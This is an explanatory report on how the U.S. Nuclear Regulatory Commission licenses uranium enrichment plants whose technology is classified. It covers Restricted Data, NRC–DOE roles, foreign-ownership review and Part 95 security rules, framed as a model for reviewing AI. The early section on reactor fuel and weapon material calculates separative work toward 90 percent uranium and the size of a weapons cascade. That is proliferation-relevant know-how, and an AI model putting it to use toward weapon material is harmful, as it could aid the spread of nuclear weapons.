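# How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses enrichment plants built on classified technology, and what the procedure offers AI review

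## Why the NRC licenses plants whose design is secret

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the independent federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants in the United States, including those that enrich uranium for reactor fuel. Private companies own the enrichment plants and neighbors may object to them, but the machines inside are classified, so the NRC cannot publish the full case for or against a license. It has received eight applications for enrichment plants since the early 1990s. The NRC divides the record into a public part and several withheld parts. Only people with government clearance may see the classified parts, and only at premises the government has cleared.

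The arrangement is relevant to AI because an agency reviewing the most capable systems would also encounter evidence it could not publish, such as a developer's trade secrets or the results of tests for dangerous knowledge.

### Reactor fuel and weapon material from the same machines

Uranium comes in isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. Only one of them, uranium-235 (U-235), splits easily enough to run an ordinary reactor. It makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, but most commercial reactors need 3 to 5 percent, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). Enrichment raises that share. Before enrichment, mills turn the ore into "yellow cake", and a conversion plant turns that into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which enrichment plants process as a gas, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet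 on Uranium Enrichment*.

A gas centrifuge is a cylinder, the rotor, that spins at very high speed inside a vacuum casing. The heavier gas molecules move to the wall and the lighter ones, which carry U-235, collect near the center. The two kinds of molecule differ in mass by less than one percent, so a single machine enriches the gas only slightly. The NRC's *Gas centrifuge* describes how the enriched stream goes on to the next cylinder and the depleted stream goes back to the previous one. Operators connect machines in a group called a cascade, in series to raise the concentration of U-235 and in parallel to raise the quantity of enriched gas.

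Laser enrichment uses light of a precise wavelength to excite only the molecules that contain U-235, which changes their properties enough for the operator to separate them. Gaseous diffusion, the older American method, forces the gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. The old government plant at Paducah, Kentucky, used diffusion, as the NRC recorded while the plant was still running. A local news report, WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah*, wrongly describes it as a centrifuge plant.

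Paducah is also the clearest example of why the technology is sensitive. The government opened the plant in the 1950s to enrich uranium for defense and later used it to make fuel for power plants, according to WKMS's *Federal agency accepts license application for General Matter's uranium enrichment operation*. Centrifuges can also serve both purposes, because the limit on enrichment comes from the plant's license rather than from the machines. Passing the gas through more stages raises the share of U-235 in the product, and at around 90 percent it is suited to nuclear weapons.

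The gap between 5 and 90 percent is also narrower than it looks. Engineers measure the effort of separation in separative work units (SWU), which they calculate from a value function of the concentration x:

V(x) = (1 − 2x) · ln((1 − x) / x)

The work needed to split a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste is P·V(product) + W·V(waste) − F·V(feed), with masses in kilograms. If the feed is natural uranium and the waste, known as tails, still holds 0.3 percent U-235, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 218 kilograms of feed and 193 SWU. The same feed would yield about 19 kilograms of 5 percent reactor fuel for about 137 SWU. A plant that has made ordinary fuel has therefore done about 70 percent of the work needed to make weapon material, because most of the work goes into removing the first nine tenths of the unwanted uranium. At 8 percent,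 the maximum enrichment in the two newest applications whose technology is public, the figure is about 80 percent.

A centrifuge cascade for weapons can be a small fraction of the size of a commercial plant. World Nuclear News' *Usec granted licence for new enrichment plant* reports that the American company USEC planned in 2007 to run 11,500 centrifuges with a total capacity of about 3.8 million SWU a year, or roughly 330 SWU per machine. That is more than a kilogram of 90 percent uranium requires, although no single machine could reach that concentration. A weapons cascade also needs far less electricity than a diffusion plant, which makes it easier to hide. Inspectors who monitor the uranium in a licensed plant in New Mexico cannot monitor every workshop where someone might take the rotor drawings.

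### Four kinds of withheld information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the basic American statute on nuclear matters, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers information on nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The Act makes this information secret without any official having to classify it, unless the government declassifies it. In principle, the rule applies whether a government laboratory or a private firm produced the information. At an enrichment plant, the standard example is the internal design of a centrifuge rotor.

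National Security Information, by contrast, is classified when an official decides, under an executive order, that disclosing it would damage national security. A typical example would be a weakness in how a plant guards its classified equipment. Orano Enrichment USA, a subsidiary of a French nuclear fuel company, has applied for a license for a centrifuge plant in Tennessee. According to the NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026), the application contains both Restricted Data and National Security Information, and readers need a clearance that matches the level of the material they want to see.

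Safeguards Information is not classified, but the law protects it. It covers the physical security of nuclear plants and material, such as where an enrichment plant places its alarms and how its guards would respond to an intruder. The remaining category, sensitive unclassified information, includes trade secrets, export-controlled data and other security-related details. Rowley (2026), an NRC project manager, gives an ordinary example in *Summary of January 14, 2026, Partially Closed Pre-Application Public Meeting*. The NRC met with the California company General Matter about early construction work for its planned enrichment plant. The agency published the attendance list and the summary of the open session, but withheld the summary of the closed session because it contained proprietary information.

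A single application can contain all four categories, and each needs different treatment. If the NRC merged them, it would tend either to demand a security clearance from someone who only needs to read a commercial secret or to protect a rotor design with only a confidentiality agreement.

### The NRC and the Department of Energy

In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear technology. The NRC took over regulating civilian plants. Weapons work, research and the government's own enrichment plants went to a body that became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977.

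The NRC decides whether a company may build and run an enrichment plant. Its staff reviews safety, security and environmental effects, attaches conditions to the license and inspects the plant afterwards. DOE has no vote on the license, but it is involved in almost every other part of the enrichment business. USEC's centrifuge was an improved version of a DOE design. DOE has committed billions of dollars to new enrichment projects, including those of Orano, General Matter and USEC's successor. It owns the depleted uranium, left over from past enrichment, that Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) intends to process at Paducah. If depleted uranium from an NRC-licensed plant counts as low-level radioactive waste, DOE must also take it at the licensee's expense, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*.

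The NRC and DOE sometimes review the same project in different roles. General Matter leases 100 acres of DOE land at Paducah, so DOE examined the environmental effects of clearing the site and published its *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026). The company submitted its application for the plant itself to the NRC. Orano's plant would stand on land owned by a local development board, and DOE is a cooperating agency in the plant's environmental review under a memorandum of April 23, 2026, according to the NRC.

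DOE kept ownership of the old diffusion plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Piketon, Ohio, and leased them to USEC, but the NRC regulated them from March 1997.

The division keeps DOE, which pays for enrichment plants, out of the decision to license them. But the two agencies share decisions about secrecy. Officials at both decide what is classified, and they have written a joint classification guide, which lists the facts about a technology that are secret. The NRC therefore does not decide alone what it may tell the public.

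### The statutory route

An enrichment plant takes in one legally controlled substance and produces another. Natural and depleted uranium are "source material", which the NRC licenses under section 63 of the Atomic Energy Act. Enriched uranium is "special nuclear material", which it licenses under section 53. A company therefore needs authority under both sections.

Until 1990 the Act treated an enrichment plant as a "production facility", grouping it with reactors, and a private builder would have needed a construction permit first and an operating license later. In the Solar, Wind, Waste, and Geothermal Power Production Incentives Act of 1990, Congress moved the licensing of enrichment plants to sections 53 and 63 and added section 193, which sets special terms for them. One license now covers construction and operation. In exchange, the NRC must prepare an environmental impact statement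 before the hearing on the license ends, and it must hold that hearing on the record before it issues the license. The NRC used to hold a separate uncontested hearing to meet the hearing requirement. In *Global Laser Enrichment, LLC (Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility)* (2026), an order dated August 26, the Commission decided that GLE's contested proceeding would count as the required hearing.

Sections 57 and 69, which apply alongside sections 53 and 63, also require the Commission to find that a license would not be "inimical to the common defense and security". The NRC applies that test to Orano's foreign ownership, in place of the ownership provisions written for reactors. That finding is hard to make unless reviewers can study the plant's central machine, so in practice the statute requires the NRC to have reviewers who are allowed to see it.

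Section 274 of the Act lets the NRC hand the regulation of many radioactive materials to individual states by agreement. A second statute, Public Law 102-486, amended section 274c(1) in October 1992 so that the NRC keeps authority over uranium enrichment plants. States can still take part in the hearings, but they don't have to build up their own staff of cleared reviewers, and a company cannot look for the state with the lightest rules.

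### The applications

The first applicant was Louisiana Energy Services, a partnership built around Urenco, the European centrifuge company. Its Claiborne plant was never built, but the Commission's decisions in the case, from 1992 to 1998, still serve as precedent. The same applicant later built a plant in New Mexico, which the NRC says is the only commercial centrifuge plant operating in the country.

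USEC began with a small test plant at Piketon, the Lead Cascade, which the NRC licensed in 2004 and which ran from 2007 to 2016. It is not in the table below, which lists proposals for production plants. The French company Areva, later Orano, obtained a license for Eagle Rock in Idaho but cancelled the project, according to World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. GLE has applied twice, under different owners. The NRC announced the first license in September 2012. The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* records its termination in January 2021, when General Electric Hitachi was transferring the company to Silex Systems of Australia and Cameco of Canada. The NRC's *Notice of Receipt of Application for License* (2026) covers the second application.

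| Plant | Technology | Applicant or owner | Main dates | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiborne, Louisiana | Centrifuge | Louisiana Energy Services | Commission decisions 1992–1998 | Application withdrawn in 1998 | NRC |
| National Enrichment Facility, New Mexico | Centrifuge | Louisiana Energy Services (Urenco USA) | Licensed June 2006; opened 2010 | Operating | World Nuclear News; NRC |
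| American Centrifuge Plant, Ohio | Centrifuge | USEC (now Centrus) | Applied August 2004; licensed April 2007 | Not built at the planned scale; Centrus turned to a 16-machine operation | World Nuclear News; NRC |
| Eagle Rock, Idaho | Centrifuge | Areva (now Orano) | Licensed 2011 | Cancelled; owner asked to end the license in 2018 | World Nuclear Association |
| GLE Wilmington, North Carolina | Laser | GLE, then majority-owned by General Electric Hitachi | Applied June 26, 2009; licensed September 25, 2012 | Not built; license ended January 5, 2021 | NRC; NRC |
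| GLE Paducah, Kentucky | Laser | GLE: Silex 51%, Cameco 49% | Applied June 27, 2025; accepted August 4, 2025; licensed November 30, 2026 | Licensed; no final investment decision | NRC; World Nuclear News |
| Project IKE, Tennessee | Centrifuge | Orano, majority-owned by the French state | Applied March 27, 2026; accepted May 21, 2026 | Under review | NRC |
| General Matter, Kentucky | Undisclosed | General Matter, a private US company | Applied September 27, 2026; acceptance announced October 29, 2026 | Under review, due April 2028 | WKMS |

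A ninth may follow, since the NRC has listed a laser proposal from a New York company, Laser Isotope Separation Technologies, among its pending fuel-cycle work.

Of the four plants that the NRC licensed before 2026, only one went into commercial operation as planned. The NRC has therefore produced several sets of staff findings and held several hearings on secret designs, but it has had only one commercial centrifuge plant to inspect year after year.

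The latest review, of GLE's Paducah plant, was much faster than earlier ones. The NRC reports that it finished in 16 months, about half the historical time. From the filing of the safety application to the license, Paducah took 17 months, compared with 32 for the American Centrifuge Plant and 39 for GLE Wilmington. But GLE had submitted a first version of its environmental report in December 2024, six months before the rest of the application. Counted from that date, the interval is 23 months, which is still an improvement but a smaller one than the NRC reports. The staff had also reviewed a laser plant from the same company before, so the Paducah case is weak evidence of how fast the NRC could review a design it had never seen.

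The NRC accepted General Matter's application about a month after it arrived. The chief executive, Scott Nolan, says the company developed a new design from scratch, but neither he nor the NRC has disclosed whether it uses centrifuges, lasers or something else. The NRC's page for General Matter (2026) includes the cover letter and two of the application's 14 enclosures, the environmental report and an affidavit. A company may withhold a method as a trade secret, and the Atomic Energy Act may separately make it Restricted Data even though a private firm invented it. Nolan has said the company will describe its technology publicly in 2027.

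## Who decides what is classified, and how foreign designs and owners are admitted

The Atomic Energy Act makes whole subjects secret, but someone still has to decide whether a given sentence in a license application falls within them. NRC and DOE officials settle most of these questions in advance in their classification guides. Foreign technology complicates these decisions because another government may have classified the same facts under its own law. Six of the eight applications since the early 1990s rely on European centrifuges or an Australian laser process, and all six came from companies that were at least partly foreign-owned.

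### From a technology to a list of secrets

A classification guide is in effect a long table of facts, or kinds of facts, that marks each as unclassified or classified. The classification level rises with the harm disclosure would do. The NRC's public notices show some of what is unclassified. In 2010 the NRC published the planned capacity of GLE's Wilmington plant, six million SWU a year, and its maximum enrichment of 8 percent. Readers can also calculate the average output of a single centrifuge from USEC's published totals. Classification begins with details that would help someone build the machine.

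DOE and the NRC tend to write classification guides in pairs, one for the technology and one for the plant's safeguards and security. For GLE's Paducah plant, the NRC uses a joint DOE/NRC guide to the SILEX laser process and a separate safeguards and security guide. The SILEX guide is classified as Secret Restricted Data, while the security guide is marked only "Official Use Only". The two agencies wrote a similar pair for the Louisiana Energy Services centrifuge plant in January 2008, but classified the technology guide at the lower level of Confidential. Separate guides let someone who handles only security documents do the work without learning the physics.

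Under 10 CFR Part 95, the NRC regulation on classified information held by licensees, a company cannot decide on its own that a new kind of fact is secret or open. A trained, authorized classifier looks up a draft's sensitive statements in the classification guide and marks the document at the highest level that any of its contents require. The classifier also has to consider combinations of facts, since a guide can make a combination secret even when each fact is public. The marking identifies the classifier and the guide so that a later reader can retrace the decision. Until an authorized classifier has examined a draft that may contain secrets, the company must protect it as if it did.

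Officials change what is classified by revising the classification guides. DOE issued its general guide to gas centrifuges in June 2002 and changed it in 2005 and 2007. The version of the SILEX technology guide that applied to the Paducah review dates from November 2016 and was almost ten years old when the NRC issued the license. In the meantime, according to the NRC, GLE had moved from bench-scale work to an industrial-sized separator at its test site. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government may declassify Restricted Data that it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

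People who lawfully hold a classified document can dispute its marking. Under Part 95, a licensee who thinks that National Security Information is classified at the wrong level is to send it to the originator or to an authorized NRC classifier, who must answer in writing. The licensee can then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of senior officials from several agencies. The rule forbids retaliation. Challenges to Restricted Data go instead to DOE under its nuclear classification regulation, 10 CFR Part 1045.

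People without a clearance have fewer options. They can propose that DOE declassify some category of Restricted Data, or request a document under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses.

### Why the licensing judges cannot reopen the question

The Commission keeps these disputes out of the licensing case. In its hearing notices, it leaves every classification decision to the responsible officials and declares those decisions "not subject to de novo review". This means the Licensing Board, the panel of NRC administrative judges that hears the case, cannot decide the question afresh without deferring to those officials. The Board cannot, for example, conclude for itself that some fact about a centrifuge is harmless and release it. The rule goes back at least to the 2010 notice for GLE's Wilmington plant, in which the Commission left the decisions to NRC officials alone.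 In its 2026 notices, it leaves them to officials "in the NRC and/or DOE".

The rule makes sense because a fact about a European centrifuge must have the same classification status in New Mexico as in Tennessee, and a Board that released it in one case would release it for every plant that uses the design. An appeal could reverse the Board's ruling but could not make the information secret again. Foreign governments also shared their designs on the understanding that the United States would protect them, and a panel of judges in a local licensing dispute is badly placed to weigh that promise. Safety disputes usually don't require publication, since cleared participants can argue about classified facts in a closed session.

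One objection to this arrangement is that the NRC's staff recommends whether to grant the license while its officials help decide which parts of the reasoning stay secret. Excessive secrecy could protect a weak review from criticism, even if nobody intended it to. An opponent without a clearance cannot read the SILEX technology guide and so cannot argue that an official misapplied it. Opponents of Orano's plant had 60 days from the notice to file their objections, and a declassification request or a lawsuit would be unlikely to produce an answer in that time.

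In Freedom of Information Act suits, Congress requires federal courts to decide afresh (de novo) whether an agency may withhold a record, including a classified one, and judges can inspect the document privately. In practice, they give great weight to the agency's explanation. This suggests that full review by a Licensing Board would rarely change the outcome but would lengthen the case.

A narrower, less burdensome check would answer part of the objection. A Board could ask whether an authorized official made the decision and used the right guide, without reviewing whether the guide correctly separates classified from unclassified information. The words "not subject to de novo review" arguably allow this, although nothing in the notices confirms it.

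### The SILEX guides in the notice for Orano's centrifuge plant

Orano's case shows why such a check might be useful. In its order on Project IKE, dated August 7 in the NRC's *Commission Orders for 2026* (2026), the Commission describes a plant that separates isotopes in a fast rotating cylinder. Yet it directs that the two SILEX guides, which cover the laser process, govern "all matters of classification" for the plant. The Commission had named the same editions of these guides for GLE five months earlier, and it does not explain in the order why it chose them for Orano.

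No NRC correction of the reference has been found, but the Federal Register printing of the notice or a later filing in the case could contain one. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on August 12, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027*.

In 2010 the NRC had done the reverse, naming centrifuge guides for a laser project, GLE's Wilmington plant. It listed DOE's general guide to gas centrifuges and the two guides for the Louisiana Energy Services centrifuge plant. It added "any later versions thereof", a phrase missing from both 2026 notices.

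Orano's rotor drawings are Restricted Data under the Act, despite the reference to SILEX, and the company's classifiers may in practice work from other guidance. But a guide to a laser process is unlikely to cover details such as rotor speed, so on its face the order leaves the classifiers without a rule for the centrifuge. The technology guide is secret, so its title is one of the few things about it that an outsider can check.

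Parties admitted to the case can raise the discrepancy by asking the Commission to reconsider the part of the order that contains the paragraph on classification. They must file the motion within ten days of the ruling that admits them, and can do so only if no clear precedent or unambiguous law settles the point. The Commission, not the Licensing Board, decides these motions, and the hearing schedule continues in the meantime. A member of the public who does not join the case cannot file one.

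### Three origins of secret technology

The enrichment machines submitted for licensing in the United States have three different origins, which affect who may share the design and what the enriched uranium may be used for.

| Technology | Owner of the technology | Who classifies it | What governs its transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| American centrifuge | Derived from DOE's design; Centrus uses DOE's inventions under license | DOE and the NRC | A contract between DOE and the company |
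| European centrifuge | Enrichment Technology Company, a joint venture of Urenco and Orano | The European partner governments; DOE and the NRC for plants in the United States | Agreements with the United States signed in Washington (1992) and Paris (2011) |
| SILEX laser process | Silex Systems, with an exclusive license to GLE | DOE and the NRC; the Australian government under its own law | A 1999 agreement between the United States and Australia |

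The American centrifuge was classified from the start. The government developed it in a program that DOE ended in 1985, and USEC later revived the design. In 2006 DOE licensed its centrifuge inventions to USEC in return for royalties on USEC's enrichment sales. The NRC's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (2025) lists American Centrifuge Operating, LLC as the current license holder for the Ohio plant. The company is a subsidiary of Centrus, USEC's successor. No foreign government contributed to the design, so no treaty restricts how the enriched uranium is used. The U.S. government could, for instance, use it in a reactor that makes tritium for nuclear weapons.

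Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed at Almelo in 1970 to develop the European centrifuge together, and they set up a joint committee to oversee matters such as security and classification. Urenco grew out of this collaboration. In July 1992 the three governments and the United States signed the agreement known as the Treaty of Washington, which allowed Urenco's centrifuges, and classified information about them, into the United States for the Louisiana Energy Services project. The treaty limits the technology and the uranium to peaceful uses and obliges the American side to protect the classified information. Once that information is in the United States, it also counts as Restricted Data, because the Act's definition covers the production of enriched uranium wherever the method was invented. NRC and DOE officials then classify documents at the plant, although other governments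 also own the information.

France joined later, under a treaty signed at Cardiff in 2005 that let Areva buy half of Enrichment Technology Company, which designs and makes the centrifuges. Urenco kept the other half. When Areva planned its Eagle Rock plant in Idaho, the four European governments and the United States signed a further agreement in Paris in February 2011 to cover centrifuge plants in the United States. In its notice for Project IKE, the Commission does not say which agreement would allow Orano's machines into the country.

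SILEX is the most unusual case because a private company invented it outside any government weapons or enrichment program. ExchangeMonitor's *GLE files NRC application for Paducah enrichment facility* (2025) identifies Silex Systems of Australia as the technology's owner, and WKMS (2025) reports that GLE holds an exclusive license. USEC paid for much of the early development, starting in 1996. In October 1999, the American and Australian governments signed an agreement to cooperate on SILEX for peaceful purposes and to protect classified information on both sides. The agreement took effect in May 2000.

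DOE announced only after that, in a June 2001 Federal Register notice, that it had classified certain elements of the process as "privately generated" Restricted Data. Australia also protects the technology under its own law.

Since then much of the work has taken place in the United States. According to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*, in May 2008 the agency approved the test loop at Wilmington, where GLE refines the process. Silex's ownership of the original invention does not entitle its staff in Australia to every classified result from Wilmington. They need an authorized channel to receive such results, and the intergovernmental agreement provides one.

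### Two reviews of a foreign owner

A foreign owner has to pass a test for the license and a separate review for access to classified information. The two overlap, but a company could pass one and fail the other.

Under sections 57 and 69 of the Atomic Energy Act, the license must not be "inimical to the common defense and security". Both sections are worded as prohibitions, but in its notices for GLE and Orano the Commission reads them as requiring an affirmative finding. Neither section caps foreign ownership or lists acceptable countries. The Commission can consider anything about the plant that bears on national security, including ownership.

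The law for reactors is stricter. Section 103 bars licenses for companies owned, controlled or dominated by a foreign person, corporation or government, although Congress relaxed the bar in 2024 for owners from OECD countries and India. Enrichment plants fell under the same rule until Congress changed the law in 1990, which made it possible to license foreign-owned enrichment companies. Congress later added an exception in Section 193(f), which prohibits a license for USEC or its successors if a foreign interest owns, controls or dominates them. As a result, the French state can majority-own a company that applies to enrich uranium in Tennessee, but it could not buy Centrus, USEC's successor, and keep the Ohio license.

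The Commission applies the same standard to lenders. A bank that finances a plant may want a claim on the centrifuges as security. NRC regulations control such claims because a default could transfer sensitive equipment to someone else. According to the notices, the Commission may add license conditions to permit other arrangements, such as a sale and leaseback, if it finds that they are not inimical to national security.

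In its review of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), the NRC determines whether a foreign interest could use its position to obtain classified information or interfere with classified work. The NRC must do this before it grants a facility clearance, its approval for a company and site to hold classified matter. Under Part 95, it considers the threat from foreign intelligence, the risk of unauthorized technology transfer, the sensitivity of the information, the extent of the foreign influence, the relevant international security agreements and the company's record of obeying the law.

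Besides ownership, the evidence includes the company's foreign directors, debts to foreign lenders, contracts with foreign parties and share of income from abroad, which it discloses on a standard government form. The company must report significant changes within 30 days. By contrast, the NRC makes its finding on the license in a single decision, though it can amend or revoke the license later.

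Opponents also have a clearer way to challenge the license finding than the review of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). In the NRC's notice for GLE, the hearing issues include whether the application meets Parts 30, 40 and 70 of the NRC's regulations, and Parts 40 and 70 contain the "inimical" test. The list does not include Part 95, which contains the FOCI factors. Some information about FOCI is public, however, because at least one published NRC safety evaluation report has a section on it.

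If the NRC finds a problem, the company can often cure it by changing how it is governed. The National Industrial Security Program, the government's common system for companies that hold classified information, offers several instruments:

- A board resolution suits a foreign shareholder too small to appoint a director. The company formally excludes it from classified information.
- A security control agreement suits a foreign minority owner with a seat on the board. Cleared American directors oversee security.
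- A special security agreement suits a foreign owner that effectively controls the company. The owner keeps a voice on the board, but independent American directors and a security committee stand between it and the classified work. Access to Restricted Data may also require a finding, with DOE's agreement, that it serves the national interest.
- A proxy agreement or voting trust goes furthest. The foreign owner hands nearly all its voting rights to cleared American citizens and keeps a say only in a few major decisions, such as selling the company.

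Companies usually add rules for monitoring communications with the parent and a technology control plan, which sets out who may see what. Each step up the list gives better protection but makes it harder for a parent with decades of enrichment experience to help run the plant.

### Urenco, Orano and GLE

Urenco's New Mexico plant was the first test of this approach. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German utilities own the rest. Louisiana Energy Services applied for the plant's license on December 12, 2003, and the staff completed its safety review on June 15, 2005, according to the NRC. The review also covered the protection of classified matter. The NRC had to be satisfied on the "inimical" test before it issued the license in 2006, so a large stake held by foreign governments does not by itself rule out a license.

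FOCI review normally protects American secrets from a foreign parent, but here the parent, Urenco, supplied the classified centrifuge design, so keeping the design from it would serve little purpose. The remaining risks are that the design leaks to a third country, or that Urenco obtains American information it does not need, such as classified details of how the government thinks someone might attack the plant.

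Orano looks like a harder case because a single foreign state holds the majority of its parent, but the company's earlier license for Eagle Rock is a close precedent. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NRC accepted Orano's license application for the Project Ike enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the NRC justified its accelerated schedule partly by the similarity between Project Ike and Eagle Rock. The NRC has since found fewer similarities than it expected and asked for more information on structural design, hydrology, fire and chemical safety, and accident analysis, according to The Vanguard USA, citing a report by the American Nuclear Society's news service. That account does not list ownership among the problems.

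The NRC had not decided on the license as of mid-November 2026. It moved the expected end of its review to June 2027 after Orano asked for more time to answer questions, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026). Because the applicant is a subsidiary of the French group, a simple board resolution would not be suitable. The applicant would more likely need a special security agreement or, if the NRC wanted more separation from the French parent, a proxy agreement or voting trust. The Commission's notice does not specify which arrangement the company has proposed.

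GLE's ownership changed after the technology was already in the country. In 2010, according to the NRC's notice, General Electric held 51 percent through its subsidiaries, Hitachi of Japan 25 percent and Cameco of Canada 24 percent. The foreign share has since risen from 49 percent to 100 percent, with Silex now holding 51 percent and Cameco 49 percent. GLE remains a Delaware company, but FOCI review also covers the American subsidiary's parents.

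The NRC examined the change of ownership before the sale closed in February 2021. GLE wrote to the agency on February 18, 2020, and supplemented its letter in August. The NRC (2021) replied on January 5, 2021, in a letter about its evaluation of foreign ownership, control or influence and of the facility clearance. The exchange took ten and a half months, even though the NRC already knew the technology and the buyers were its Australian inventor and an existing Canadian shareholder. A buyer without those ties might well have waited longer.

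When the NRC (2026) licensed the Paducah plant in November 2026, it approved a project with no American parent. Cameco's minority stake also understates its influence. WKMS reports that Cameco will buy all the uranium the plant enriches, under an exclusive agreement that Silex announced in September. A minority shareholder that is the only customer can put pressure on a company through its orders as well as its votes, which is why the FOCI form covers foreign contracts and foreign income.

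## Clearing the company and its site, and checking them afterwards

The foreign ownership review is one step toward a facility clearance. The NRC also has to approve the company's security plan and examine the site, and the company's leaders need clearances of their own. The rules are in 10 CFR Part 95, *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* (1980), which applies for as long as a company holds anything classified. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations, gives the text as of June 5, 2026.

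Two recent amendments make little difference to enrichment companies. In December 2025 the NRC set § 95.7 to expire on January 8, 2027, unless the agency extends it. Under that section, normally only a written interpretation by the agency's General Counsel binds the Commission. In March 2026 the NRC added references to Part 53, its new licensing route for reactors. Most of the clearance procedure dates from 1997 and 1999. A larger revision may follow, because Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 required the NRC to rewrite its regulations as a whole.

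### Requesting a facility clearance

A company has to request a clearance as soon as it needs to handle the NRC's classified information, even if its staff will only read the papers at the NRC's offices. The same requirement applies to contractors and consultants.

The history of the centrifuge shows why contractors matter. In 1972 A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment program, joined a Dutch engineering firm, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. He translated German centrifuge documents, and at the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan with knowledge of the designs and their suppliers.

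The request names the site and any clearance that another agency has granted. If no agency has granted one, the company adds a floor plan, information on foreign ownership and a Standard Practice Procedures Plan, its security plan for classified matter. The NRC reviews the plan and decides whether a clearance would be consistent with the national interest. It also conducts a security review of the site. Meanwhile, the company requests personal clearances for its key managers and appoints an employee who is a U.S. citizen as facility security officer.

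The NRC can skip most of this by accepting a clearance from another agency with an industrial security program, such as the Department of Defense or DOE. It can also grant an interim clearance while investigations continue.

The company's senior manager and its security officer must always hold clearances that match the facility's. Other officers and directors can remain uncleared if the board formally excludes them. The board's resolution must name each person and affirm that they will have no access to classified information and will not hold a position that would let them harm the classified work. The board can also exclude someone from only the higher levels of classified information, so that a director cleared for Confidential matter does not see Secret matter.

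The program is small. The NRC's *Draft OMB Supporting Statement*, a paperwork estimate from about 2024, counted 20 licensees under Part 95, 16 of them reactor operators. Only four of the 20 kept classified matter themselves. The others needed access to it only at government offices or other cleared sites. The NRC expected 16 clearance requests a year and estimated 40 hours of company time for each. That average is unlikely to describe an enrichment plant, since many requests concern contractors that a licensee sponsors.

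The NRC allowed 1,250 staff hours a year to process all the Part 95 paperwork, or about 60 percent of one full-time job. By comparison, it expects to spend about 8,750 staff hours reviewing the safety and security of Orano's plant alone.

Responsibility for clearances appears to have moved between NRC offices. Part 95 still directs companies to the Division of Security Operations, which belonged to the NRC's security office. But the NRC's 2026 notice for Orano directs anyone who needs a cleared site to apply to the Division of Fuel Cycle, which also manages the licensing review. This makes the two reviews easier to coordinate, but it also makes one division responsible both for keeping a license on schedule and for a clearance that could delay it.

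### Why Part 95 stops at Secret

Part 95 covers Confidential and Secret information but not Top Secret, the highest of the three levels. According to the regulation, this is because nobody may send Top Secret information to licensees or to others within the scope of an NRC license. A company therefore cannot get an NRC facility clearance for Top Secret information.

This restriction has little effect on an enrichment company, because the technology is classified below that level, as the guides for SILEX and the Louisiana Energy Services centrifuge show. It would matter if the government had Top Secret intelligence about, say, a plan to steal centrifuge parts. NRC officials could consider the intelligence when they set requirements for the plant, but they could not show it to the company. They would have to turn it into an instruction at a lower level, which the company would have to follow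 without seeing the evidence.

### Protecting documents and machines

Much of Part 95 concerns ordinary office security. A company must keep Secret documents in a safe or a locked steel cabinet, with further protection, such as alarms or guards, outside working hours. Confidential documents need the same kind of container but not the extra protection. Employees must choose lock combinations at random and may not use birthdays or telephone numbers. If someone finds an unattended container open, the company must try to establish by the next day whether anyone has seen the contents.

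Part 95 provides two kinds of protected area for equipment that, like a centrifuge, does not fit in a cabinet. A Restricted Area is for equipment that is too large or awkward to protect in the usual way during working hours but that staff can lock up afterwards. A physical barrier must keep outsiders from seeing or hearing what is inside. A Closed Area is for equipment that has to stay where it is, which would include a hall of running centrifuges. The NRC must approve a Closed Area in advance. A cleared employee or an approved device controls the entrance, and visitors without the right clearance or a need to know must have an escort wherever they might otherwise see something classified.

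Some of the office rules don't suit an enrichment plant well. For example, Part 95 normally requires companies to check at the end of each day that staff have locked everything away, but it waives the check during continuous 24-hour operations, which is how enrichment plants run.

The rules on guards also have a gap, because they don't mention Secret Restricted Data about enrichment, the category that includes the SILEX guide. Guards need an L clearance, the lower of the NRC's two levels, if the site holds Confidential Restricted Data. They need the higher Q clearance if it holds Secret Restricted Data about nuclear weapons and their regular duties require access to it. A guard who had to see Secret Restricted Data about enrichment would still need a Q clearance under the general rule on access.

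Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, have limited access to classified information. With written authorization from the NRC, a company may show them National Security Information that is relevant to their visit. The authorization does not cover Restricted Data, such as the design of a rotor. Inspectors can still learn a good deal about what a plant is producing by weighing and sampling the uranium and looking for changes in the piping, none of which reveals how the machines work.

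### Marking, mailing and computing

A document that contains Restricted Data has no declassification date, and its author needs to mark only whole pages, not each paragraph, as classified or unclassified. This saves the author work but leaves more for whoever later prepares a public version, since a page marked Secret may contain only one secret sentence.

Companies may send classified documents only to approved sites, in two sealed, opaque envelopes. The inner envelope shows the classification, and the outer one gives no sign that the contents are classified. They can send Secret documents by registered mail or through an approved overnight delivery company, whose employees do not need clearances. The recipient signs a receipt for each Secret document. Equipment that cannot go by these routes needs its own transportation plan. This requirement matters particularly for centrifuges, because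 Centrus makes them in Tennessee and runs them in Ohio.

A company may not process classified information on any computer system until the NRC or another responsible agency approves the system and its security procedures. When GLE sought a clearance for a new headquarters, it submitted a cyber security plan, a test report and a risk assessment. According to the cover letter in the NRC's files, all three contained Secret information. The public can therefore learn that GLE tested the system but cannot read the results.

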